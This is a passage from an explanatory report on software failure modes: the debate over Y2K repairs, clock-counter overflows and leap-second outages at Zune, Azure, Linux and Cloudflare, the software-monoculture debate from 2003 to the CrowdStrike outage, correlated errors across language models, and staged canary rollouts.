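Defenders of the repairs reply that the late starters were not a true comparison group. The Senate committee argued that the United States had more computers, more closely connected, than countries such as Italy, Spain and Russia. It also thought outsiders had underestimated how much work late starters did in the last two months of 1999, when they could use tools and knowledge that others had paid for. Multinational companies had repaired the systems in their offices around the world and pressed their host countries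 to prepare. The management scholar Stuart Umpleby adds that many organisations simply switched off equipment for the rollover, because some of it was vulnerable only at that moment.

Quiggin finds the first reply absurd for a country as rich as Italy. Countries with older computers should also have suffered more, since old programs were most likely to use two-digit years. He asks how borrowed repairs could have helped if the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that each needed a separate check, and why Australia did not save money by borrowing too.

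That answer is a stronger objection to checking individual devices than to repairing ordinary software. An Italian firm could install an accounting program that an American supplier had already paid to repair, but if every customer had waited, the supplier might not have had a correction ready. For devices with built-in chips, the evidence supports Quiggin. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of these chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had reduced the estimate to 0.001%. A great deal of checking must have gone into equipment that was never at risk, although some testing was needed to find that out.

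In Italy, according to the Senate committee's list, court computers in Naples and Venice failed, a court in Bari accidentally erased its 1999 data, and about 20 small towns reported problems. In France, more than 15% of small businesses had faults in their finance, personnel or production systems. The flaw was therefore still common in 2000, but most owners dealt with it quickly, roughly as one would expect under "fix on failure". The pattern was the same in American surveys before the rollover, which found that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K faults and that the public had noticed almost none of them.

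"Fix on failure" depends on somebody noticing the failure, and in Sheffield nobody did for four months. Quiggin exempts critical systems that must run continuously, but that exemption would not obviously cover a screening program that processes blood tests in batches. A better rule would also exempt programs whose wrong answers look plausible and can hurt people.

It also depends on having enough people to make the repairs. Suppose five technicians look after 200 businesses and each repair takes one technician a day. If ten businesses fail together, the last is working again after two days, but if all 200 do, the last waits 40 days. Quiggin wrote the essay *Y2K* 25 years after the event. In reply, a laboratory software engineer argued that if all of a laboratory's blood-testing instruments had failed at once, urgent samples would have piled up and spoiled. Quiggin's best answer is that Y2K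 failures were spread over many months, so the queue would have been shorter than people feared.

In the same essay he observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind, and that researchers have published almost no serious evaluation. Several kinds of evidence could have settled more of the dispute:

- **Old programs with the clock set forward.** Researchers could have run unrepaired copies in a laboratory, counted the faults and timed the repairs. This would have shown directly what the spending prevented, and anyone with an archived copy could still try it.
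- **Matched organisations.** A fair comparison would pair hospitals or banks that had similar programs of similar age but had made different preparations. Comparisons between whole countries mix up preparation with dependence on computers.
- **Packaged and custom software.** If late starters were safe because they received other people's repairs, their custom programs should have failed more often than their packaged ones. If the danger was small to begin with, the difference should be slight.
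- **Dates of purchases and repairs.** Invoices from Italian firms would show whether they really did little or did a lot in November and December 1999.

On the existing evidence, it was sensible to repair the most important programs but not to try to check nearly everything. It is not known how much was spent on each, so there is little support for either the claim that most of the total spending was wasted or the Senate committee's judgement that it was necessary.

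### Why prevention was possible

Y2K met four conditions that a flaw in an AI model may not. The first was a known date. Managers could count back from 1 January 2000 and decide when each stage had to finish. (Some Unix systems have a similar deadline in 2038, when a counter runs out.)

The flaw was also easy to recognise. A programmer who had never seen a payroll program before still knew to look for years written with two digits, and software companies sold tools that did part of the searching. OMB told GAO that these tools removed the worry about a shortage of technicians.

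Testing a single program took little effort because the tester only had to change the date. Testing large connected systems could take far more, and the Pentagon skipped the test on the satellite computer that then failed.

Most owners could repair the flaw themselves or get the repair from a supplier, because they had the source code or a support contract and could take a system out of service for a weekend. Owners of devices with built-in chips usually could do neither and would have had to scrap the equipment, but very few of those devices used the year.

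## Clock, counter and leap-second defects

Storing the year as two digits is one of several ways software can mishandle time. Some programs count time with a number that eventually grows too large for the memory set aside for it. Others mishandle dates such as 29 February and the last day of a leap year, or the leap second that timekeepers occasionally add to the world's clocks. Such defects have frozen music players, shut down cloud servers and disrupted an airline's bookings. Engineers found one in the Boeing 787 that could have cut the aircraft's main electrical supply in flight.

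### How a counter runs out

Computers keep time by counting ticks. A counter with b bits (binary digits) can hold 2^b different values, so if it ticks every t seconds, it overflows after 2^b × t seconds, which usually means that it returns to zero. A counter that must also hold negative numbers uses one bit for the sign, so it overflows after half as many ticks and jumps to the most negative number it can hold.

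| Counter | Ticks to overflow | Length of a tick | Time to overflow | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 and 98 | 2^32 | 1 millisecond | 49.7 days | the computer's last start |
| Boeing 787 generator control unit | 2^31 | 1/100 second | 248.6 days | the unit's last start |
| Some HPE solid-state drives | 2^15 | 1 hour | 3 years 270 days | the drive's first hour of use |
| GPS week number | 2^10 | 1 week | 19.6 years | 6 January 1980 |
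| Unix time (32-bit) | 2^31 | 1 second | 68 years | 1 January 1970 |

For the first three rows, the manufacturers published the time to failure but not the size of the counter, so the table lists the sizes that fit those times.

An overflow does no harm if the program allows for it. For example, a program whose counter runs from 0 to 255 and then restarts at 0 might set an alarm at 250 for ten ticks later. It stores the alarm time, 260, as 4. If it then checks whether the counter has passed 4, it sounds the alarm at 251, nine ticks early. If it instead subtracts the starting value from the current one and checks whether ten ticks have elapsed, it sounds the alarm on time, because 4 − 250 wraps round to 10. The two versions behave identically until the first overflow.

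Microsoft's *Computer Hangs After 49.7 Days* attributes the Windows 95 and 98 freezes to "a timing algorithm" in one system file. Windows NT 4.0, a version for servers, had a milder fault of the same kind. After its tick counter wrapped back to zero, Windows NT 4.0 miscalculated the time since the last timer event, according to Microsoft's *WM_TIMER Messages May Stop Being Delivered to Programs*. Programs then stopped doing anything that depended on a regular timer, though the keyboard and mouse still worked. The Windows 98 correction is dated June 1999, almost four years after Windows 95 went on sale. Most people switched their computers off at night, so few machines ran for 49.7 days.

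### Counters that start together

GPS and Unix time count from a fixed date, so every copy overflows at the same moment. The other counters in the table measure how long a particular machine has been running, so they overflow at different times on different machines unless the machines started together.

Suppose 10,000 computers have the Windows defect, nobody restarts them, and their starting times are spread evenly over 49.7 days. About 200 will freeze each day. But if a power cut restarts all 10,000 at once, they will all freeze together 49.7 days later. Any event that restarts a whole fleet has this effect, including the repair of an earlier failure.

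Each of the Boeing 787's four main generators has its own control unit. In 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive (Federal Register, 2015) after Boeing found in laboratory testing that a unit would shut down after 248 days of continuous power. If the crew had powered up all four units together, all four would shut down at the same time, in any phase of flight, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current. The FAA warned that the pilots could then lose control of the aircraft.

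The immediate remedy was to switch the power off and on at least every 120 days, which took an hour's work and cost about $85 per aircraft. The interval allowed for human error, because the counter would reach only 240 days if an airline missed one power-off and did the next on time. A permanent correction took much longer. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave airlines 12 months from November 2018 to install new software in the units. For the 55 affected aircraft on the American register, the FAA estimated labour at $23,375, plus up to $74,800 for related updates.

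The solid-state drives show why spare equipment doesn't protect against a defect it shares. In November 2019 a supplier told the server manufacturer HPE that certain drives would fail after 32,768 hours of use. HPE warned in a bulletin, copied in the defect database BugZero, that neither a failed drive nor its data could be recovered, and that drives put into service together would probably fail at almost the same time. Servers often spread data over several drives so that one or two can fail without any data being lost. But the owner of a new server normally switches on all its drives at once, so they would all reach the limit at about the same time.

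The oldest affected models went on sale in late 2015, so the first drives could have reached the limit a few months before the warning. Drives launched in mid-2017 would not reach it until early 2021. Owners had to install the fix themselves, and HPE reissued the bulletin unchanged in October 2020, mainly to prompt customers who had not yet done so.

HPE has since warned of two similar defects, at 40,000 and 70,000 hours. Neither number is a power of two, so a simple overflow of the hour counter does not explain them. Both defects could also affect other manufacturers' equipment. Buying servers from two companies is therefore no protection if both companies use drives from the same supplier.

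### GPS weeks and the year 2038

GPS satellites broadcast the date partly as a week number from 0 to 1,023. The number returned to zero in August 1999 and April 2019, and will again in November 2038. A receiver that does not allow for this will give a date 19.6 years in the past. The 2019 rollover brought down a wireless network that New York City used to program traffic lights and collect data from police number-plate readers.

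Manufacturers often handle the ambiguity by windowing, a method many programmers used for Y2K. The receiver assumes that the date falls in the 1,024 weeks after a date built into its software. This moves the failure to the end of that period, which differs from model to model. A receiver that worked normally in April 2019 may therefore still fail later, on a day its owner has no way of knowing. Newer GPS signals use 13 bits for the week number, so it repeats only every 157 years.

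Many operating systems and programs use Unix time, which is the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Where software stores it as a signed 32-bit number, the count runs out at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, the affected software will show a date in December 1901. Most modern operating systems use a 64-bit number, which would last about 292 billion years. The risk lies in older industrial equipment, and in databases and file formats that still allow only 32 bits for a date.

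As with Y2K, some failures come early. Since January 2018, a program with this limit has been unable to calculate the date of the last payment on a new 20-year loan. The defect is harder to find than a two-digit year because a 32-bit time looks like any other whole number.

### Two leap-year failures

On 31 December 2008, 30-gigabyte Zunes, music players made by Microsoft, froze around the world. The player's clock counted days from the start of 1980, and a short piece of code turned the count into a year by subtracting one year's days at a time. In simplified form:

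```c
while (days > 365) {
    if (is_leap_year(year)) {
        if (days > 366) {
            days = days - 366;
            year = year + 1;
        }                        /* if days is exactly 366, nothing changes */
    } else {
        days = days - 365;
        year = year + 1;
    }
}
```

On the 366th day of a leap year, `days` is more than 365, so the loop continues, but it is not more than 366, so nothing is subtracted and the loop never ends. The player first went on sale in November 2006, so this was the first such day since its release. Microsoft told owners to let the battery run down and restart the player the next day, when the count would be 367 and the loop would end normally. The players could work again without an update, but the defect would return on the last day of 2012.

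Microsoft's cloud service, Windows Azure, had a leap-day failure in 2012 that did not resolve itself as easily. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* describes the sequence of events. Azure's customers rent virtual machines, simulated computers that can share a physical server.

1. When a virtual machine started for the first time, a program inside it, the guest agent, created a security certificate valid for one year. It found the expiry date by adding one to the year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so the guest agent failed and stopped.
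2. A second program on the physical server waited 25 minutes to hear from the guest agent, then restarted the virtual machine, which failed in the same way.
3. After three such failures, or 75 minutes, this second program concluded that the server's hardware must be faulty.
4. The software in charge of the cluster, a group of about 1,000 servers, took the server out of use and moved its virtual machines to healthy servers. There they needed new certificates, failed again, and caused those servers to be classed as faulty too.

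Like AT&T's 1990 failure, this one cascaded through the procedure meant to contain a fault. But Microsoft had set a limit, so automatic repair stopped and engineers took over once enough servers in a cluster had been marked as faulty.

Virtual machines that were already running had valid certificates, but the defect spread faster because Microsoft was installing a new version of its platform software in many clusters, which required new certificates. The leap day began in UTC at 4 p.m. Pacific time on 28 February, and those clusters reached the limit exactly 75 minutes later. Engineers identified the defect at 6:38 p.m. At 6:55 p.m. they stopped customers everywhere from starting or changing applications, a step Microsoft had never taken before. They began sending a tested correction to all clusters soon after 2 a.m., and by 5:23 a.m. most were back to normal.

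Seven clusters had only just begun the software update, and Microsoft chose to return them to an older version with a corrected guest agent. An update normally takes many hours because it keeps part of each customer's application running throughout, but this time the engineers updated every server in the seven clusters at once. They had tested the package on one server and confirmed that the virtual machines started, but had not checked whether those machines could reach the network. They could not, because the package contained a networking component meant for the newer version. At 2:47 a.m. every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its connection, including those that had been healthy. Other Azure services ran on these clusters, so customers elsewhere lost service too.

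A second mass update repaired most of the damage by 8 a.m. but left some servers corrupted, and staff restored them by hand. Microsoft did not report all services healthy until 2:15 a.m. on 1 March, 34 hours after the first failure. By then, 29 February had been over in UTC for ten hours, so even the faulty program would have created valid certificates. Microsoft gave all customers of the main affected services a 33% credit for the month, whether or not they had lost service.

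### Why leap seconds exist

Atomic clocks define a second of constant length. The Earth's rotation is slightly irregular, and for most of the past half-century a day has lasted a little more than 86,400 atomic seconds. Without correction, clock time would slowly drift from the position of the sun.

Since 1972, timekeepers have kept UTC within 0.9 seconds of the time given by the Earth's rotation by adding a leap second when necessary. The last minute of that day has 61 seconds, and the clock reads 23:59:60 before midnight. Timekeepers had added 27 leap seconds by 2022, most recently in 2016, according to Prothom Alo's *Global timekeepers vote to scrap leap second by 2035*.

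Unix time has no number for the leap second, 23:59:60. The Some Bits blog post *leap second 2016* explains that the standard defines a day as exactly 86,400 seconds, so many systems set their clocks back by one second to fit in the extra second. A program that reads the clock twice during that time may get an earlier time on the second reading.

### The Linux failure of 2012

The leap second at the end of 30 June 2012 exposed a defect in the kernel, or core, of Linux, the operating system on most internet servers. The kernel set its main clock back one second but did not update the separate record of the time it used to wake sleeping programs, so that record was now a second ahead.

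Many server programs repeatedly sleep for a fraction of a second and then check for work. When a program tried to sleep for half a second, the timer's record of the time was already past the wake-up time, so the kernel woke the program immediately. With no work to do, the program went back to sleep and was immediately woken again. This "busy loop" could repeat thousands of times a second and keep the processor fully occupied. It badly affected Java programs and MySQL database servers.

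The failure affected Reddit, Mozilla, Gizmodo, Lifehacker and other sites, according to TechSpot's *Software engineers and timekeepers rejoice*. It also disrupted the booking system of the Australian airline Qantas and stranded passengers, as 许 (2026) recalls in the *China Science Daily* article *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*. The leap second came at midnight UTC, 10 a.m. on a Sunday in Sydney.

Without restarting the server, administrators could end the loop by setting the clock to the time it already showed. This made the kernel correct the timer's record.

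The next leap second, in 2015, did much less damage. NDTV's *2015 leap second causes minor disruption to internet services* reported that over 2,000 network nodes failed and that traffic took about ten minutes to return to normal, with no obvious effect on users.

### Cloudflare's negative time

Cloudflare's network delivers websites for other companies and answers queries to the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. For some customers, Cloudflare's software had to query another DNS server, called a resolver, before it could answer. The software timed each resolver so that it could favour the fast ones.

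Graham-Cumming, in *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*, explains why DNS queries failed on 1 January 2017. The software timed each request by subtracting the clock reading before it from the reading after it. Resolvers usually replied within a few milliseconds. If the clock went back one second during a request that took 5 milliseconds, the result was −995 milliseconds. The software averaged its measurements, and a few such results made the average negative. It then passed the average to a random-number function that cannot accept a negative limit. The function stopped with an error, and the DNS query failed.

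The trigger harmed few of the copies, because a request had to be in progress at exactly the wrong moment. At the peak, about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare failed. Engineers confirmed the problem within 34 minutes. Their correction, which added a single character, was tried on one machine at 00:55 UTC and in one data centre eight minutes later. Most of the affected data centres had it by 02:50, and the last errors ended at 06:45.

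Programmers can avoid this mistake by measuring durations with a monotonic clock, which only moves forward and has no connection with the date. Go, the programming language Cloudflare had used, did not offer one to ordinary programs until August 2017. Strowes, in *Reviewing the 2016 Leap Second*, mentions another failure that night, caused by a defect in certain versions of Cisco's network software.

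### Smearing the extra second

Google and some other large operators avoid the repeated second by "smearing" it. They slow their clocks by about 11.6 microseconds per second from noon before the leap second to noon after it, which adds up to one second over the day. The smeared clock differs from UTC by half a second at midnight and agrees with it again by the following noon, without ever going backwards or showing 23:59:60.

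Smearing removes the trigger, so it protects programs whether or not anyone has found their defects. It works only if all the machines that compare times smear in the same way, and operators have not agreed on a single method. Meta, for instance, spread the second over about 17 hours. Around midnight, a server with a smeared clock and one without differ by up to half a second, so a message may appear to arrive before it was sent. That error is also far too large for financial and scientific systems that need the true time to a small fraction of a second.

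### The end of the leap second

In November 2022 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, where governments decide on units and standards of measurement, voted to raise the 0.9-second limit by 2035. The resolution, published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), asked for a new limit that would avoid leap seconds in UTC for at least a century, and for a plan to present at the next conference in 2026.

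Meanwhile the Earth had begun to turn faster. If that continued, timekeepers might have to remove a second for the first time, and clocks would go straight from 23:59:58 to 00:00:00. This negative leap second would not make time run backwards, so it might not trigger the defects of 2012 and 2017. But no computer has had to apply one in normal service, so nobody knows how many programs would fail. 许 reports that experts put the chance of a negative leap second by 2035 at 30%.

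This risk led the committee to bring the proposed date forward from 2035 to 20 May 2027. According to minutes of a March 2026 meeting published by BIPM, most member states' representatives wanted the change "as fast as possible". The conference adopted the new date on 15 October 2026 and raised the limit from 0.9 seconds to 3,600 seconds, or one hour. UTC should then run for centuries without a correction. Leap seconds have only come at the end of June or December, so 31 December 2026 is the only usual date left before the new rule applies.

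The new rule could expose other defects. Some radio stations broadcast the difference between UTC and the Earth's rotation in a code that covers only −0.9 to 0.9 seconds, and they have until 2040 to update it. Other software may also have the old limit built in, and would fail only when the difference first exceeds it. This should be easier to manage than a leap second, because the difference grows slowly and anyone can track it. Dickinson (2026) notes in *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'* that timekeepers in the distant future may have to add minutes or even an hour. Programmers would then have to handle a larger correction without recent experience of small ones.

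### Finding time defects before they strike

An ordinary test runs on the current date, on a recently started machine. The test would have to run for eight months to reach the 787's limit, and each new version of the software would reset the count to zero. Trying a release on a few machines first does not help with a calendar defect either, because those machines reach the date when all the others do.

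Testers can set the clock forward, as they did for Y2K, but they must choose the right dates. A test on 29 February would have found the Azure defect, and one on 31 December of a leap year would have found the Zune's, but neither test would have found both. To reproduce the Linux leap-second defect, testers had to let the kernel insert the extra second itself. Setting a server's clock to just after midnight on 1 July 2012 would not have triggered the busy loop, because setting the clock stopped it.

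A neater way to catch overflow defects in running-time counters is to start the count close to its limit. The Linux kernel does this with one of its tick counters, which overflows five minutes after every start on 32-bit machines, so a developer who mishandles the overflow usually finds out the same day.

Searching the code can find defects that appear only on dates no tester thought of. Searches can look for code that adds one to the year without checking the day, calculates durations from the ordinary clock, or stores times in 32 bits. After the leap-day outage, Microsoft reviewed its code for date errors and improved the tools that search for them automatically. Cloudflare began inspecting all its code for uses of time intervals that a leap second could disrupt. Engineers at both companies had learned from an outage which pattern to search for.

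Staggered restarts can keep an unfixed defect in a running-time counter from hitting every copy at once. If an airline had started a 787's four control units 30 days apart, the first would have shut down on day 248 while the other three kept running. The power-off that the FAA required restarted all four together, so it protected the aircraft only if operators repeated it in time. Staggering the ages of drives in one server similarly protects stored data. Staggered restarts do not prevent failures from GPS week rollovers, leap days or the 2038 overflow, because restarting a machine does not change the date.

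## The argument over software monoculture since 2003

Staggered restarts make identical copies fail at different times. A more drastic protection is to avoid running identical copies. Computer scientists call it a monoculture when most machines run the same software, a term borrowed from farming, where it means planting a field with one crop. In 2003 seven security experts warned that Microsoft Windows had become a dangerous monoculture. Critics replied that variety costs money and creates its own dangers, and the argument has since spread to AI models.

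### One operating system, one set of flaws

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and five colleagues argued that a single flaw in Windows could expose most of the world's computers to attack. They drew a comparison with farming, where a grower with several crops doesn't lose them all to one blight. In *Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier, one of those colleagues, gave the example of the Irish potato famine, when one disease ruined genetically identical potatoes.

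The paper distinguishes two threats to society. The first is an attack on something unique, such as an airport's flight control computers, which the owner can spend heavily on guarding. The second is an attack that cascades, with each infected computer attacking others. Cascades are easy when nearly all computers have the same flaws, because the attacker doesn't have to guess what the next one runs. Identical spares would have those flaws too, so the paper recommends using different kinds of computer.

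The 2003 paper "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry. It also called for Microsoft to offer its Office programs on rival systems, because many customers stayed with Windows only to keep using Office.

A trade group whose members objected to Microsoft's market power commissioned the paper, according to The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages*. Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a security firm that worked for Microsoft, and lost his job when the paper came out. @stake would not say whether he had resigned or been fired, but said that Microsoft had not asked for his dismissal, according to Bridis (2003), *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism*.

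### Slammer's ten minutes

One of the paper's examples was Slammer, a worm that had begun to spread eight months earlier, shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and Slammer did this through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached over 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all.

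Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that the worm disrupted emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington, and some of Bank of America's cash machines. Many sites began blocking the traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had long since infected almost every machine it could.

A limit on market share that halved the number of vulnerable machines would have spared half the victims, but the rest would still have had no time to react. Each infected machine sent about 4,000 copies of the worm a second to random internet addresses. About one in 57,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine found a new victim roughly every 14 seconds. At that rate the number of infected machines doubles about every ten seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds. With half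 as many vulnerable machines, each attempt would have been half as likely to succeed, and the measured doubling time would have risen to about 17 seconds.

Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, so an up-to-date machine was safe even though it ran the same product. Geer and his co-authors did not think patches were enough. Microsoft was issuing one about every six days, faster than most users could install them, and operators of critical systems were afraid to install them without long testing.

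### What a second system costs

Microsoft's spokesman complained in eWeek's *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims* that the paper "fails to point out the advantages" of monoculture. Dave Aucsmith listed some of them in an exchange with Geer, *Monoculture* (2003). A company that standardises on one system pays less to buy, operate and maintain it, and needs only one version of each in-house program. Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft for the same reason, even though one design defect could ground the whole fleet.

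Variety also takes skill. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) objected that staff running two operating systems must watch for flaws in both. Bradner (2004) called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". He accepted that an organisation with ten unrelated systems would have only about a tenth of its machines at risk from one flaw, but thought it nearly impossible to find more than three unrelated systems for personal computers.

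By 2010 Schneier agreed with much of this. He wrote that one system set up by experts is far safer than two set up by people who know each less well. He also thought the potato comparison too simple, because two computers with the same operating system may have different settings, firewalls and antivirus programs. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. An intruder also needs only one way in, so a network with two systems has the weaknesses of both.

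That last objection is much weaker when the danger is an outage. Suppose each system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of total failure in any month, and the systems fail independently:

| Systems in use, in equal shares | Chance that some machines fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 | 1% | 1 in 10^30 |

The average loss is the same in every row. Variety makes partial failures more frequent and total failures extremely rare. A hospital that could treat urgent patients with half its computers should therefore prefer two systems. But if every patient's treatment depends on both systems, the second one does nothing but double the chance of a stoppage.

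However, it is hard to achieve independence by buying different products, because they often contain the same components, such as the solid-state drives that failed after a fixed number of hours. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was also in a shared component, a free one that many websites used to encrypt their connections.

Identical copies have one more advantage, which is that a problem in one warns of the same problem in the others. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that copies of a program share the work of watching for flaws and attacks, and alert the others when they detect one. This could work well against local triggers, but against Slammer the alert would have had to spread and take effect within a few minutes.

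### Three kinds of attack

In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. The Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider held a workshop on the risks and reported the results in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008). They concluded that the value of variety depends on the weakness an attacker uses:

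- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a machine is set up. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one careful configuration for everyone.
- Technology attacks exploit mistakes in the software itself. A monoculture makes them worse, because one method works on every machine.
- Trust attacks start from one captured machine and exploit the trust that others place in it. Variety makes them easier, because the attacker has more kinds of machine to try.

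The workshop proposed artificial diversity as a defense against technology attacks. A tool automatically rearranges each copy of a program differently, for instance by changing where it keeps its data in memory, without changing what the program does. An attack written for one arrangement then usually fails on another. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called a monoculture combined with such diversity "a very sensible defense".

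Rearranging each copy of a program does little against accidental failures, because every copy keeps the same mistakes in its logic. AT&T's misplaced `break` would have survived in every switch. When rearrangement stops an attack, it often does so by crashing the program. A crash is better than a successful attack for someone protecting secrets, but perhaps not for someone who has to keep a telephone network running.

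### Who pays for brittleness

Most companies did not diversify their software. Three years after the paper, they were still betting that diversifying would cost more than it was worth, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*. The argument revived in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

In *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (2024), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan blamed market incentives for brittle systems. Backup systems and slow, careful releases are a constant expense. When a vendor's product fails, the vendor bears only a fraction of the damage, and its customers have also saved money by doing without backups. Brittle systems are therefore profitable until they break. Schneier and Raghavan wanted regulation to require companies to keep breaking their own systems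 on purpose and repairing the weaknesses they find, as Netflix does with a tool that causes failures.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, blamed weak competition law. EFF's *CrowdStrike, Antitrust, and the Digital Monoculture* (2024) called on regulators to stop vendors from locking customers in and to make products work together so that customers could mix them. It also pointed out that another CrowdStrike update had disrupted computers running two versions of Linux in April 2024, but few organisations ran CrowdStrike on those versions, so hardly anyone noticed.

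Market share is a poor guide to this danger, though. CrowdStrike had only 18.5% of the market for its kind of product in 2023, by an estimate The New Republic cites, so a 50% limit on any one security product would not have affected it. Microsoft said the update hit less than 1% of Windows machines (Internet Governance Project, 2024). The damage was so large because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks, and a regulator would have to look at concentration within each of those industries.

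Roslyn Layton opposed any government intervention. She argued that large security firms prevent attacks every day, and that the market was already punishing CrowdStrike, whose share price had fallen by a quarter. Schneier and Raghavan expected such losses to be temporary. Layton also cited Birman and Schneider in favour of concentration, but their conclusion was about defending similar machines from attackers and does not cover a vendor that sends all its customers a bad update.

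### Harm without a failure

A monoculture can also do harm when no software fails. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled two firms, each hiring one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms then choose in random order, and the second takes the best remaining candidate on its list.

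Suppose there are three candidates, worth 30, 20 and 10 to either firm. Human evaluators put the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under one of the paper's standard models of ranking errors, a firm can expect to hire someone worth:

| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 22.41 | 22.29 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 22.77 | 22.36 |

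A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 22.36, less than the 22.41 each would get if both relied on people. A more accurate rival takes the best candidate more often, and a firm that chooses second from the same list gets no independent assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm gains by using the algorithm but both end up worse off than if they had relied on people.

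The loss in this example is only about 0.2%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) set a limit on the possible loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The effect also requires competition for the same people, loans or trades, so it does not arise among copies of a program that do unrelated work.

### Different language models, the same mistakes

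Buying AI models from several companies may not prevent a monoculture, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

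Some of this agreement may come from the tests. If the official answer to a question is mistaken, good models will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Forecasts of real events avoid that problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% for independent forecasters. A high correlation is not always a fault, since well-informed forecasters will all be wrong about a real surprise.

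Majority voting has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but those that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Fifteen models that were each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would have produced a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

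These studies measured wrong answers to set questions. They did not test whether one event could stop models from different companies at the same time, and a faulty update to one company's model would normally leave the others running. A second supplier may therefore protect a business well against an outage but poorly against a shared misjudgement. To guard against shared misjudgements, Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends human review and rule-based checks as well as models with different training. A fixed payment limit, for instance, still works when every model makes the same mistake.

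## Staged rollouts and canary releases

A company that runs the same software on all its machines can use a staged rollout to avoid changing them all at once. It applies a change to a small part of the fleet, checks the results and then extends the change step by step. For a few days the fleet runs two versions, so a defect in the new one cannot stop every machine. Large internet companies do this routinely, but Google Cloud and Cloudflare still had worldwide failures in 2025 because they sent settings and data to their machines by a faster route than programs.

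### Why internet companies adopted canaries

Companies that sold boxed software tested each version at length, and their customers then changed it as little as possible, but online services change constantly. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, writes in *Advancing safe deployment practices* that, small hardware failures aside, change is the main cause of Azure's reliability problems. Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that new programs and settings trigger most of the company's incidents.

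Never updating software would leave security flaws open, and saving up changes for one large release makes it harder to find the change that caused a problem. Both companies therefore recommend small, frequent releases that reach a few users first. Engineers call the first machines to receive a change the canary, after the birds miners took underground because poisonous gas overcame them sooner than people.

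Companies then automated the checks. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared Google system that analyses canaries during a release. Netflix and Google also built Spinnaker, a free tool for canary and other types of release. The navigation company Waze uses Spinnaker and estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley).

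### From staff to the whole fleet

Microsoft's *Safe deployment practices* gives the example of a large Microsoft team that releases changes through five "rings":

| Ring | Who receives the change | What it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Microsoft staff | Most of the faults that users would notice |
| 1 | Customers who use many parts of the product | Faults in areas the team tests little |
| 2 | Public accounts, ideally free ones | Faults that appear only at scale |
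| 3 | Large internal accounts and European customers | More faults of scale, and international ones |
| 4 | Everyone else | |

Azure uses two entire regions as its canary, running some of Microsoft's own services and services from invited customers. A pilot stage then adds more kinds of hardware, and after that the change spreads region by region. Azure pairs its regions so each can hold copies of the other's data, and it updates one region of a pair before the other.

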